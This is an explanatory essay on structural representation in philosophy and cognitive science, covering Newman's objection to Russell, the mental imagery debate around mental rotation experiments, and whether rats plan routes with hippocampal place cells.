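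According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan largely accepted that a bare mathematical correspondence explains nothing, and replied that she had always meant a correspondence between natural relations. But she argued that Shea's arbitrary mappings are also productive, in a weaker sense she calls "substitutional". The scrambled rule allows some novelty when combined with the rule for angles, because three waggles at a new angle would mean 60 metres in a new direction. It still can't extend to a new number of waggles, which is the kind of novelty Shea's argument concerns.

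They also disagree about whether bees rely on the relations among dances. Shea thinks bees need only the information each dance carries about the location it indicates, and that the orderly relations among the dances are a by-product. Shea (2023), in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, draws a similar distinction more generally. In some families of representations, similar states stand for similar things, as when similar rates of firing in the brain represent similar numbers of items. He argues that this differs from structural representation, though writers often treat the two as the same.

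### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman had stated the problem in general form in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). A year earlier, Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Someone who hears notes of different pitches, for example, may infer that their causes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but she can't know what that respect is like in itself. Newman compares such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

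Newman explains structure with a group of acquaintances. In a drawing of the group, each person is a dot, and a line joins the dots of any two people who know each other. If *A* knows *B*, *B* knows *C*, *C* knows *D* and *D* knows *A*, and the other two pairs are strangers, the drawing is a ring. It has the same structure as the group, although knowing someone is a different relation from being joined by a line.

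The claim that these four people form a ring by acquaintance is informative, and it would be false if *A* and *C* also knew each other. But the claim that they form a ring by some relation or other is true of any four objects, because one can list four suitable pairs and call the list a relation. Newman argues that Russell's position amounts to a claim of this second kind. If we know only that some relation or other gives the unperceived world a certain structure, then we know nothing about that world except how many things it contains.

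A defender of Russell might reply that the relation has to be real and that a list doesn't count. In considering this reply, Newman calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Suppose we have four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that connects *a* to each of the others but doesn't connect the others to one another. A list of the three pairs would be fictitious, but "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation that connects exactly those pairs. The defender then has to say that this relation is trivial and that the structure of the world comes from an important one. Newman answers that we can't compare the importance of two relations if we know only which things they connect.

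Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928 that his own statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. He added that he had never really meant them. He had always assumed that perceptions and unperceived events could overlap in space and time, and that people could perceive this overlap, which he called co-punctuality.

How much Russell conceded is disputed. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that he conceded very little. Landini thinks that Russell took Newman's point to apply only where the number of events is finite, and that a "not" is missing from the letter, though he admits that the typescript shows no sign of the omission. In his view, Russell needed only to assume a known correlation between perceptions and their causes, and could keep the rest of his position. Either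 way, Russell answered the objection by adding to bare structure a specific connection between perceptions and the events outside them.

### One structure, many targets

Even when the relations have names, a structure can fit more than one thing. A ring of four dots matches Newman's acquaintances, the four seasons and the points of the compass. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, calls this the uniqueness problem. If a mental state represents whatever it maps onto homomorphically, it always represents several things, because several things always fit. A more detailed structure fits fewer things, but that doesn't solve the problem. Few things match a street map of Oxford, but another copy of the map does, and nobody thinks the map represents its copy.

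Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, raises a related worry about rival mappings from bee dances to places. Two mappings can both preserve structure even though one matches a particular dance to the place with the nectar and the other matches it to somewhere else. Collins compares this with language. The word "dog" could have meant cats, but speakers and hearers settled on using it for dogs. Similarly, the history of bees that danced and bees that found nectar selects one of the mappings. Collins builds on this with a theory in which causal history determines which thing a representation is about, and structure determines what it represents about that thing. For example, a photograph of one identical twin fits the other equally well, but it represents the twin who reflected the light that made it.

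### Restricting the relations

Shea responds more directly to the charge that isomorphism is trivial by counting only correspondences between natural relations. The user must be able to detect and respond to the relation among the representations, and the things in the world must matter to the user's success. Shea's map of Oxford qualifies because he can measure routes on paper, and the shortest route in centimetres is also the shortest on the ground. The match needn't be exact, since a map with one point slightly out of place is still useful. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he adds that the system must actually use the correspondence.

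This restriction blocks the recipe from the music class, because the function that recipe produces for a scrambled pairing is usually not a natural relation. It is also stronger than requiring only "real" relations, which Newman's alphabet example showed to be inadequate. *Isomorphism in mind* (Whitmyer, 2000) concludes that realism about properties is too weak a constraint if isomorphism alone is supposed to make something a representation. Shea doesn't rely on isomorphism alone. "Has a name from a different alphabet" may be a real relation, but it makes no difference to whether a bee finds food.

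The restriction rules out little when there are few elements. Artiga discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound, which may come from a hunting bat, and off when there isn't. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise. Both ratios are genuine physical relations, and they correspond. But two states and two conditions allow only two pairings, and one of them is bound to match "faster" with "higher", so the match is unimpressive, as any natural correspondence is when there were few ways for it to fail.

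A correspondence can pass Shea's test without being natural in Palmer's sense, although Shea calls the correspondences that pass "natural isomorphisms". The arrow diagram of the rods is only functional in Palmer's sense, but it can pass because anyone can see which letter an arrow runs from and which it runs to. That spatial relation matches "longer than", which matters to someone choosing a rod. Conversely, patches of film that differed only in how much infrared light they let through would represent length naturally in Palmer's sense, but they would fail Shea's test for a user who can't see infrared.

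The two distinctions happen to agree on both waggle rules. The smooth rule is natural in both senses, because "more waggles than" and "nearer than" are each transitive and asymmetric by nature. The scrambled rule preserves a relation that comes from a list.

### Fixing the relations in advance

Isaac thinks the triviality objection confuses two levels at which people assess isomorphism claims. At the formal level, they compare mathematical models and can prove that the models match. At the theoretical level, they claim that two things in the world have parts and relations that mirror each other, and they need some reason to expect this, such as a mechanism that produces the match. The objection rests on the fact that one can always construct a matching model of the right size, but this is a fact about models and doesn't show that the things themselves match.

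Isaac illustrates the mistake with numbers. The whole numbers and the fractions can be paired one to one, but their usual orders don't match, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3. A mathematician could invent a new order for the fractions that matches the whole numbers, but this wouldn't answer a question about the usual order. He makes the same complaint about Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that every physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Putnam divides the system's history into stretches and labels them afterwards with the steps of the computation, so he guarantees the match by stipulation.

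Scientists are rarely free to do this. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that the wiring from the eye carried some structure of the scene to these cells, but not which features the cells responded to. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells responded to moving edges at particular orientations. Hubel and Wiesel couldn't define a feature to fit their recordings, because only features that reached the cells through the eye were candidates.

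Some philosophers, following David Lewis, hold that nature privileges certain relations. Isaac requires less. On his account, a relation gets its status from a procedure in which researchers accept it as a candidate before they find out whether it matches. This is a good answer to anyone who invents a relation after the fact, and it suggests asking when the researchers chose the relations in any reported isomorphism. It helps less to explain what a dance means to bees, since bees don't choose candidate relations. Isaac says that physiology, ecology and evolution constrain mental representations, which brings back the kind of biological facts that Shea relies on.

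Meeting Isaac's conditions doesn't change the grade of a case either. Someone who compares the rods two at a time and draws an arrow for each result has chosen her relations in advance, and her procedure explains why the diagram matches the rods. Her claim of isomorphism is far from trivial, but the match is still only functional.

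## Mental images that turn: why behaviour alone does not reveal the grade

A person can think of a square without anything in her head being square. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman therefore argued that researchers should compare the relations among several objects with the relations among their internal representations, instead of looking for a likeness between an object and its own representation. Whatever represents a square should be closer to whatever represents a rectangle than to whatever represents a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. Shepard and Chipman called this kind of match a second-order isomorphism. In Palmer's terms, the represented world is a collection of shapes, and the represented relation is similarity.

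### The shapes of American states

Shepard and Chipman tested the idea on 15 US states, which form 105 pairs. People judged how similar the states were in shape, once from memory, given only the names, and once while looking at the outlines. The two sets of judgements were very similar, and both depended on identifiable features of the real outlines, such as whether a state's borders are straight or irregular.

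From an ordering of 105 pairs by similarity, a researcher can use multidimensional scaling, which Shepard had helped to develop, to place the 15 states as points on a plane so that more similar pairs lie closer together. Fifteen points have only 30 coordinates, so the order of the 105 distances leaves little freedom in where the points go, except that one can shift, turn, flip or resize the whole arrangement. Researchers can therefore map how a person arranges a set of shapes without examining any single representation. They now apply a method based on the same idea to language models, as *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) notes.

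This match was not trivial in the way Newman described, because Shepard and Chipman named the relation beforehand and the judgements from memory could have disagreed with those from sight. But we can't tell from it which of Palmer's grades the representations reach. Each state might correspond to a point in some internal space, where nearness stands for similarity. Then if Colorado is close to Wyoming and Wyoming is close to Utah, Colorado can't be far from Utah. People might instead remember a few verbal facts about each state, such as "straight borders" or "has a panhandle", and count the facts that two states share. A memorised table of 105 numbers would also produce the same judgements, although a table could just as well contain distances that no arrangement of points could have.

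### A triangle with nothing triangular in it

Second-order isomorphism treats each shape as a unit and leaves open what goes on inside its representation. In 1975 Shepard also described a match for single objects, which he called an "abstract first-order isomorphism". As Kosslyn explains it, the brain represents a triangle with separate representations of its corners and sides that stand in the proper relations to one another, not with anything triangular.

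This shows that a physical isomorphism isn't needed, but it doesn't establish a natural one. Suppose a triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres, and you represent it by three numbers with a note of which sides meet. The parts and relations match, but you could change the 5 alone to a 9, and no triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 9, because the two short sides together couldn't span the long one. If you instead represent the corners by three positions in a grid like the one Kosslyn described, no distance between two of them can exceed the sum of the other two distances. Moving one corner also changes two sides at once, as it would on paper. Both records have Shepard's abstract isomorphism, but only the grid has a claim to Palmer's natural grade.

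Kosslyn attributes the stronger property to mental images. In his view, one can't assign meanings to the parts of an image arbitrarily, because each part has to fit the others. If two states of an image stand for a small and a large object, a state between them has to stand for an object of intermediate size. These are claims about inherent constraints, and psychologists looked for evidence of them by timing people as they did things with images.

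### One second plus the angle

The best-known evidence comes from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971). Eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed a rigid arm made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, in orientations that differed by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, the two objects were mirror images, so no rotation could align them. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could while keeping errors to a minimum. Because mirror images have the same bends and the same numbers of cubes, participants could not answer by spotting a feature that only one object had.

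When the orientations were identical, people took about 1 second to answer "same". At 180 degrees they took between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the person. In between, the time rose in a straight line for every participant. Only 3.2% of the answers were wrong. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average rate at roughly 60 degrees per second, so for an angle of θ degrees a typical response time was about

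1 + θ/60 seconds,

or 2 seconds for 60 degrees and 3 seconds for 120. Someone who needed 6 seconds at 180 degrees was managing 36 degrees per second.

Half of the "same" pairs differed by a rotation in the plane of the page, as when someone turns a photograph on a table. The others differed by a rotation in depth, which changes a drawing in a much more complicated way because some arms of the object look shorter and others longer. People took no longer to judge these pairs. This makes sense if they represented the solid objects, but would be odd if they were manipulating the flat drawings. All eight participants said that they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they couldn't do this faster than a certain speed.

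Participants must have spent some of the response time deciding what to do. In some blocks of trials they knew the axis and direction of the rotation in advance, and this made them at most 20% faster. Shepard and Metzler tentatively inferred that the rotation itself might take up about 80% of a typical response time.

### Passing through the angles between

A solid object can't rotate from 80 degrees to 0 without passing through the angles in between. If some internal process obeys the same law by its own nature, it represents changes of orientation by a natural isomorphism, and response times should rise with the angle, as they did. A propositional record gives no reason to expect this, because if memory contains something like ORIENTATION (OBJECT, 80), a process can replace the 80 with a 0 in one step, as fast as it could replace a 20.

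The straight line alone doesn't prove that anything passes through intermediate orientations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* recounts that Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task and argued that people took longer at larger angles because they glanced back and forth more often to compare the two pictures. Shepard and his student Lynn Cooper avoided this problem by showing one tilted letter at a time and asking whether it was normal or backward. Response times again rose with the tilt, though less neatly.

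Cooper also tested the intermediate orientations more directly. She asked people to imagine a many-sided shape turning inside an empty circle, and showed them a real shape partway through. If it appeared at the orientation the imagined shape should have reached by then, people took the same time to tell whether it was the normal or the mirror-image version, however far the imagined shape had turned. If it appeared at another orientation, their response time rose linearly with the angle between the two. This is good evidence that someone turning an image from 0 to 120 degrees is at some moment prepared for 60. Cooper had told people to imagine a rotation, so they might have been trying to give her the results she wanted. But that explanation doesn't fit the 1971 experiment, in which nobody had told the participants to use imagery.

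### A cube on its corner

Palmer pointed out in 1975 that turning an object changes its orientation but not the arrangement of its parts, so the response times can't be used to work out how people represent that arrangement. In a different task, he asked people to imagine moving one part of a figure across a gap to join another part. They took more than twice as long when the parts cut across the natural groupings of the finished figure as when the parts followed them, even if the parts that had to move were virtually identical. The movement was the same in both cases, so Palmer attributed the extra time to regrouping the lines.

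The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a related argument with a puzzle in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery* (1979). He asked people to imagine a wire-frame cube on a table, then to imagine it balanced on one corner with the opposite corner directly above. He told them to hold one fingertip at the top corner and point to the other corners with the other hand. Of more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, only one answered correctly. Most assumed that four corners remained and often placed them in a horizontal square halfway up.

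A cube balanced on one corner has six corners between the bottom and the top, which together form a zigzag ring. We can label each corner of the cube with three digits, each 0 or 1, for its position from left to right, front to back and bottom to top. The balanced cube stands on 000, and 111 is at the top. Each step from a 0 to a 1 follows one edge, and the three edges that leave a corner all make the same angle with the diagonal, so each step rises a third of the total height. The corners 100, 010 and 001 are therefore one third of the way up, and 110, 101 and 011 are two thirds of the way up.

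Anyone who looks at a real wire-frame cube with this puzzle in mind can see at once that more than four corners remain. If people had an internal copy of the cube's spatial layout that they could turn and inspect, they should see this too. Perhaps a cube is too complicated to hold steady in the imagination. Hinton found that people did better when he asked them to rotate a figure of just three edges in the same way, which partly supports this explanation. But he also noticed that many people found the whole cube, in its usual position, easier to imagine than those three edges, which would be strange if difficulty depended on the number of lines in an inner picture.

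Hinton concluded that people use structural descriptions, which divide an object into parts and record how the parts relate to chosen directions such as up and down. The usual description of a cube has a top, a bottom and upright sides. When the cube stands on a corner, it is easier to describe as two tripods, one upside down, with a zigzag ring connecting their feet. A person who has only the usual description can't easily switch to the other. Hinton accepted that images pass through intermediate orientations, but attributed this to continuous variables inside a description. He added that Shepard also recognised that the response times didn't show a spatial isomorphism between image and object. If Hinton is right, the match could be natural for orientation and only functional for the arrangement of the parts. However, he presented the tasks as informal demonstrations and did not measure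 people's performance under controlled conditions.

### A different process for every format

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, the psychologist John Anderson (1978) argued that no such experiment could settle the matter. A mental format produces behaviour only together with the processes that operate on it, so nobody can test a claim about the format by itself. A rival theory can often predict the same behaviour by combining a different format with suitably adjusted processes.

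The recipe from the music class shows how. Suppose one theory says that people have inner pictures, and that a process *T* turns each picture into the next. A rival theory has descriptions instead, and a one-to-one mapping *f* gives the description that corresponds to each picture. The rival needs a process *T\** that takes a description *d* to

*T\**(*d*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*d*))).

To define *T\**, we find the picture that matches a description, see what *T* would do to it, and describe the result. If *T* turns a picture of an arm at 80 degrees into one at 79 degrees, *T\** turns a description that contains the number 80 into one that contains 79. The rival can do this without drawing any pictures, by subtracting 1. If each subtraction takes a sixtieth of a second, removing 80 degrees takes about 1.3 seconds. Adding the 1 second that people need even at 0 degrees gives a total of about 2.3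 seconds, the same as for a picture that turns at 60 degrees per second.

A theory of inner pictures needs a rule similar to the rival's subtraction of one degree at a time. If that rule is arbitrary and adopted only to fit the data, the same complaint applies to both theories. If the picture is an array of dots, a computer can rotate it by 80 degrees in a single pass, by moving each dot directly to its final position. Response times would then not increase with the angle. Neither format produces the straight line without an added process that works in small steps.

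Anderson's argument applies to Palmer's grades because the natural and functional grades differ in where a constraint comes from. With his recipe, a theorist can impose any constraint that one format has by nature on another format through the process. The two theories then predict the same behaviour, although the person's representation has a natural isomorphism in one theory and a functional isomorphism in the other.

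Anderson built a deliberately crude model to show how hard mental pictures are to refute. In it, images are rectangular arrays of coloured dots, linked to one another and to strings of words. In his example, several overlapping pictures represent a chess position. They leave out part of the board and put the black king in the wrong place, and one is labelled "knight attacks king". Pylyshyn had objected that people can call up an image straight from a phrase like "my living room", which they couldn't do if they had to search through a stack of pictures. In Anderson's model, the words lead directly to the right picture.

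Anderson also allowed two ways to choose between theories that predict the same behaviour. Theorists can prefer the simpler or more efficient one, which might at least show whether people have one code or separate codes for words and images. Or they could use "decisive physiological data".

### Borrowed space

Kosslyn and his colleagues asked people to memorise a map with seven locations, imagine it, and scan from one location to another. The locations form 21 pairs, each a different distance apart, and scanning time increased linearly with distance. Kosslyn inferred that images preserve distance. He proposed that they occupy a functional space like that of his stored grid, not a literal screen in the head.

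Zenon Pylyshyn, whose critique began the debate in 1973, thinks that this idea assumes the constraints of real space without explaining why a "functional" space would have them. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, he contrasts the two kinds of space. An object has to cross the middle of a real table to get from one end to the other. A program can read the cell in one corner of a stored grid and then the cell in the opposite corner without visiting any in between, and this takes no longer than reading two neighbouring cells. If the programmer makes it step from neighbour to neighbour, scanning will take longer over greater distances, but only because she knows that real space works that way and has added a rule to imitate it, and she could add the same rule to a list of propositions.

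This objection is strong where movement is concerned, but it doesn't remove every advantage of the grid. Even without a rule about stepping, the distances between three cells can't be 3, 4 and 9. So if a program can't change the retrieval formula, the grid has some of the constraints of space by its own nature, but not the one that would explain scanning times.

Pylyshyn himself attributes the way an image unfolds largely to what the person knows or believes. Most people who imagine dropping a ball from ten feet and then from five will find that the first fall takes longer, but nobody concludes that gravity acts on the image. He predicts, from unpublished experiments by Ian Howard, that they would also imagine a heavier ball falling faster. Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them on a rod. Their timing implied that they expected the rings to fall at a constant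 speed and the heavier ones to fall faster, both of which are wrong. If people make the same mistakes when they imagine a falling ball, the constraints on the image come from their beliefs about falling and not from anything in the brain that behaves like a falling ball.

One of Kosslyn's own results fits this explanation. In a control condition, people focused on one location in an imagined map and then decided whether another object was on the map, without being told to scan. The distance between the two did not affect how long they took. Kosslyn takes this to show that the delays in the main experiment came from scanning an image. But it also suggests that people can get from one part of an image to another without crossing the space between, which they shouldn't be able to do in a medium with inherent spatial constraints.

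Belief explains mental rotation less well. Shepard and Metzler asked only for fast and accurate answers, so participants had no obvious reason to imitate the slowness of a turning object. Pylyshyn and others have suggested that people compare the objects piece by piece instead of turning the whole image. Such comparisons could also take longer at larger angles.

### Kosslyn's replies

Kosslyn concedes that his critics can explain each of his results without images, but he replies that they would need a separate and often contrived explanation for each, whereas images explain them all. Besides scanning and rotation, he cites experiments on size. People take longer to find a part of an animal if they imagine the animal small. They also take longer to find a cat's claws in an image than its head. Without imagery, they confirm that a cat has claws faster than that it has a head, and they associate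 claws with cats more strongly. In another experiment, people imagined walking towards an object until it seemed to overflow their view. Larger objects overflowed at greater distances, but the angle they filled at that point was roughly constant, at around 20 degrees for an image that was still entirely visible.

Anderson would allow this kind of appeal to simplicity. But Pylyshyn also has a single explanation for many of these results, which is that people know that small things are hard to make out and that large things fill the view from further away. The result about the cat's claws doesn't obviously favour either side, because knowing that claws are small could itself make someone take longer over them.

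Kosslyn's other reply relies on Anderson's exception for physiology. Parts of the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, contain a map of the retina, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. In a 1978 footnote, Kosslyn mentioned that images might occur as patterns on such a surface, which would give them real space as well as functional space. From the 1990s, he and his colleagues used brain scans to look for these patterns. They reported that imagining objects with closed eyes activated the primary visual cortex, and that small and large images activated different places there, roughly the same places that seeing small and large objects would activate.

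If images do work this way, they reach a higher grade for some relations than a stored grid does. Adjacency on the cortex would represent adjacency in the scene, which is a physical isomorphism. Length would be preserved less well, because the map gives far more cortex to the centre of the field of view than to the edges. The longer of two lines in the scene can therefore cover the shorter distance on the cortex.

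Pylyshyn doesn't think the scans settle the matter. He argues that images are not two-dimensional displays, that they don't share the layout of the retina, and that people's capacity for imagery is independent of their capacity for vision. The rotation experiments give him some support. A flat map doesn't explain why people can turn objects in depth as quickly as in the plane of the page. People blind from birth also show the effect of angle on response time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and researchers generally presume that they rotate something they know by touch or movement.

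Some psychologists think that both sides set too strict a requirement for mental images. *Depicting second-order isomorphism and "depictive" representations*, a brief report from 2002, attributes to Pylyshyn the view that picture-like representations can explain something only if they have a certain first-order isomorphism with the world. It proposes considering systems that need only represent similar scenes in similar ways. Such a system might help to explain why imagining resembles seeing, but it would not settle the dispute over the grade of isomorphism, because the judgements about the shapes of states are compatible with several formats.

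The dispute remained open in 2014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* estimates that most experts probably still accept some form of the picture theory, but says the version that Kosslyn and two colleagues defended in a 2006 book is much disputed. Experts disagree about whether anything picture-like produces the experience of imagery, though hardly anyone now denies that people have the experience.

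Recordings from single cells have been more informative about rotation than about pictures. In 1989 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues trained a monkey to move a handle at a right angle to the direction of a light. Cells in its motor cortex each fire most for movements in one preferred direction, so the researchers could calculate an overall direction by adding up the active cells' preferred directions, weighted by how strongly each cell was firing. After the light came on, this overall direction began near the light and swept through the angles between until it reached the direction of the movement. The intermediate directions therefore appear in brain activity and not just in response times, although nothing in the cortex has to turn and the cells form no picture. But the same cells can signal a direction without sweeping round to it, as they do when the light first comes on. The sweep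 therefore seems to depend on the process that drives the cells rather than on a limit to the states they can take.

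## Place cells in the rat: when a correspondence is put to use

The monkey's motor cortex runs through a series of directions before the monkey moves the handle. A rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory, runs through sequences of places, and there is some evidence that rats use these sequences to decide where to go. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that individual cells in the hippocampus fire most when the rat is in one place. One of these place cells may fire in the north-east corner of a box and another halfway along the west wall. By recording enough of them, researchers can estimate where the rat is from its brain activity alone. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* draws on recordings of up to 295 place cells at once, from rats searching for liquid chocolate in a square arena 90 centimetres across.

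Philosophers are interested in a correspondence between the nearness of places and the way place cells affect one another. When a rat walks from one place to the next, the cells for the two places fire in quick succession, and repeated firing of this kind strengthens the connections between them. Cells for nearby places therefore come to excite each other. Co-activation, the tendency of one cell's firing to bring on another's, represents nearness. The cells' physical layout does not have to match the arena. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, points out that place cells next to each other in the hippocampus need not respond to nearby places, unlike neighbouring cells in the visual cortex.

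A rat could make good use of place cells without this relation. If it gets food by pulling a lever in the north-east corner, the cell for that corner could come to trigger the pull. Co-activation matters only if the rat does something that involves several places at once, such as planning a route.

### Sequences in a resting rat

When a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells sometimes fire in an order that matches a path. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* reports that such a replay runs through an earlier journey in about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Since the rat's surroundings aren't changing, the order presumably comes from the connections among the cells.

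The sequences can also cover places that the rat has never visited. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* describes rats that could see food in an arm of a maze that they could not yet enter. Their cells fired in sequences that matched paths along this arm, and the rats preferred it once they could go in. This looks like planning, although sequences leading away from the food were about as common as sequences leading to it. A sequence could also match a future path without the rat having anticipated it. In the model in *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay*, randomly connected clusters of cells produce sequences spontaneously, and later experience links these sequences to places. This alone wouldn't explain why the rats' sequences favoured the arm with the food.

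The evidence that rats choose routes in this way is mixed. *The hippocampus as a generative model* cites studies in which the sequences predicted where rats went next in an open arena, and others in which they traced an unpleasant path just before the rats avoided it. But when researchers related the sequences to both past and future behaviour, they found no link with the rat's next choice. The sequences more often traced places where the rat had found rewards before and places it had not visited recently, so they may help to train the rat's brain for later decisions. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to critics of his book of the same name, Shea (2021) accepts that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

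### How a network can find a short path

Suppose a rat at S can reach food at F through A or B. The route through A is 60 centimetres long (50 to A, then 10 to F), and the route through B is 70 (35 to B, then 35 to F). Suppose also that each place has one cell, and that activity takes one millisecond to pass between two cells for every centimetre between their places. The numbers are invented, but they make a replay of the 60-centimetre route last 60 milliseconds, which is realistic.

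If activity starts at the cell for F and spreads in all directions, it reaches the cell for A after 10 milliseconds and the cell for B after 35. It reaches the cell for S after 60 milliseconds by way of A, and would take 70 by way of B. The rat only has to head for the place whose cell first passed the activity to the cell for S, so its brain doesn't need to add up distances.

Published models give place cells different roles in planning. In *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, a network of place cells runs through possible paths that fit the maze's layout, and the model chooses between them by how strongly a second group of cells, which has learned about rewards, responds along each path. In *REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025), place cells help the animal recall its goal, and the planning itself needs only grid cells, each of which fires at many places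 arranged in a triangular pattern.

Even if rats plan with place cells, they may not plan with co-activation. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp raised this problem in *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021), a response to Shea's book. She distinguished three systems that place cells might belong to:

- The brain keeps a list of the pairs of places between which the rat has moved, each entry being like a short sentence. Co-activation helped to write the list, but planning uses only the entries.
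- The brain runs through one chain of cells at a time and uses the time each step takes as a measure of how close the places are.
- Activity spreads through the whole network at once, as in the example above.

Shea agrees that much of the replay evidence fits the list, and that a list would not support his claim that co-activation represents nearness. He thinks the chains would support the claim, but that only the spreading network should be called a "cognitive map".

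### The grade of the match

Co-activation is not distance, so the match isn't physical. It would be natural if co-activation had the constraints of distance by its own nature, but the strength of the connections mostly doesn't. On a flat floor, A is as far from B as B is from A, but one cell can excite another strongly and get little excitation back. No four places on a flat floor are all equally far from one another, but four cells could all excite one another equally. In this respect, the connections are like the arrows between the letters of the rods. The connections match the floor because the rat's movements shaped them.

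The cells also have no permanent arrangement. When a rat's surroundings change, its place cells can suddenly switch together to a new pattern of activity. Two cells that fire at neighbouring places in one room may fire at places far apart in another. *Place Cells, Grid Cells, Attractors, and Remapping* describes this switch as one of the earliest and most striking findings about place cells.

The time that activity takes to spread is closer to being a natural match. Activity can never take longer to get from A to C than from A to B and then from B to C, because it can go through B. The length of the shortest walk obeys the same rule for the same reason. The rule holds for any choice of connections, so it doesn't have to be imposed. Real cells may follow it less exactly, since a cell may need input from several others before it fires. The network also still has to learn the other constraints,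 such as equal distances in both directions. Overall, the match with distance is functional, though the network may satisfy one constraint without learning it.

### Sensitivity and success

The grade of a correspondence doesn't determine whether the rat uses it. Many philosophers therefore also require that the system exploit the correspondence. In the version Shea has developed since *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well this relation matches one in the world.

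To illustrate sensitivity, Shea mentions the colour of neurons, which has no effect on how the brain works. If place cells differed slightly in hue, and the cells for places further north happened to be redder, "redder than" would match "further north than" perfectly. The match would even be natural, like that of the infrared patches of film, but the rat couldn't use it to find its way north, because no cell responds to the colour of another.

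The route-planning example shows how success can depend on the match. If the delay for the 50-centimetre stretch rose from 50 milliseconds to 65, the route through A would take 75 milliseconds and the rat would choose the longer route. The match need not be exact. The rat still chooses correctly if the delay for this stretch is anything under 60 milliseconds, or if every delay in the network is doubled. But it isn't enough for longer stretches to have longer delays. The rat could still choose the wrong route if, for example, each delay in milliseconds were the square of the distance in centimetres, divided by 50.

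| Route | Distance | Proportional delays | Squared delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 50 + 10 = 60 cm | 50 + 10 = 60 ms | 50 + 2 = 52 ms |
| Through B | 35 + 35 = 70 cm | 35 + 35 = 70 ms | 24.5 + 24.5 = 49 ms |

With squared delays, the rat takes the longer route. The delays for the separate stretches are in the right order, but they do not add up like lengths. The patches of film had the same weakness when their shades were in the right order but did not add up that way.

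Either condition is hard to test in a real rat. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* notes that damage to the hippocampus makes rats worse at finding hidden goals, but this damage destroys both the cells and the relations among them. A better experiment would change the connections while leaving each cell tied to its place, and check whether the rat began to choose longer routes. Another could interrupt replay. Researchers usually look for replay during bursts of fast activity called ripples, but *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* shows that it also occurs without them, so interrupting only the ripples would miss some of it.

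### Is a match enough?

The philosopher Robert Cummins thinks isomorphism alone makes one thing represent another. In a 1996 book he described a driverless toy car with a slotted card inside it. As the car moves forward, a pin follows the slot and turns the wheels, so the car stays on any track whose bends match the slot. For Cummins, the slot's shape makes it represent such a track, and use only determines which track the car applies it to. This makes errors easy to explain. If someone puts the car on a track with different bends, the slot still represents what it did before, and the car crashes because it is using the slot for the wrong track. However, the view faces the uniqueness problem, because the slot represents every track of the same shape, including tracks that no car will ever visit.

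Those who hold a two-factor view think representation requires both a match and use. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, recounts an example from the philosopher William Ramsey, in which driftwood on an uninhabited beach happens to form a map to a nearby lake. Ramsey thinks it represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map. Cummins could reply that the driftwood already represents the way, and that nobody has yet applied it to anything. This is partly a disagreement about the word "represent". But if we want representations to explain behaviour, the two-factor view is more helpful, because a match that nothing uses can't explain why a rat reached its food.

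Tonneau doubts that the requirement of use makes sense inside a head, where nobody is reading the map. The route-planning network suggests that it does, because later processing uses the map simply by responding to whichever signal arrives first, without needing an inner reader who understands it.

Gallistel's "functioning isomorphism" is a two-factor view with an extra condition, which Morgan (2013) describes in *Representations gone mental*: causal relations between the internal and external systems must produce and maintain the match. Place cells meet this condition because walking around shapes their connections. Shea doesn't require it. He thinks that if a brain rhythm happened to have ten steps, an animal could use them to keep track of ten stages in a plant's life, even if plants had played no part in producing the rhythm.

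### Maps and detectors

In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey asked what an internal state must do to count as a representation. He accepted that internal models qualify when a system uses them in place of the thing they model. But he thought that neuroscientists often apply the word "representation" to mere receptors, states that respond reliably to something and set off a reaction. A gun's firing pin responds to the trigger and fires the gun, as its designer intended, but it doesn't represent the trigger. By this standard, a single place cell looks like a receptor, while a network of place cells used to plan routes looks like a model.

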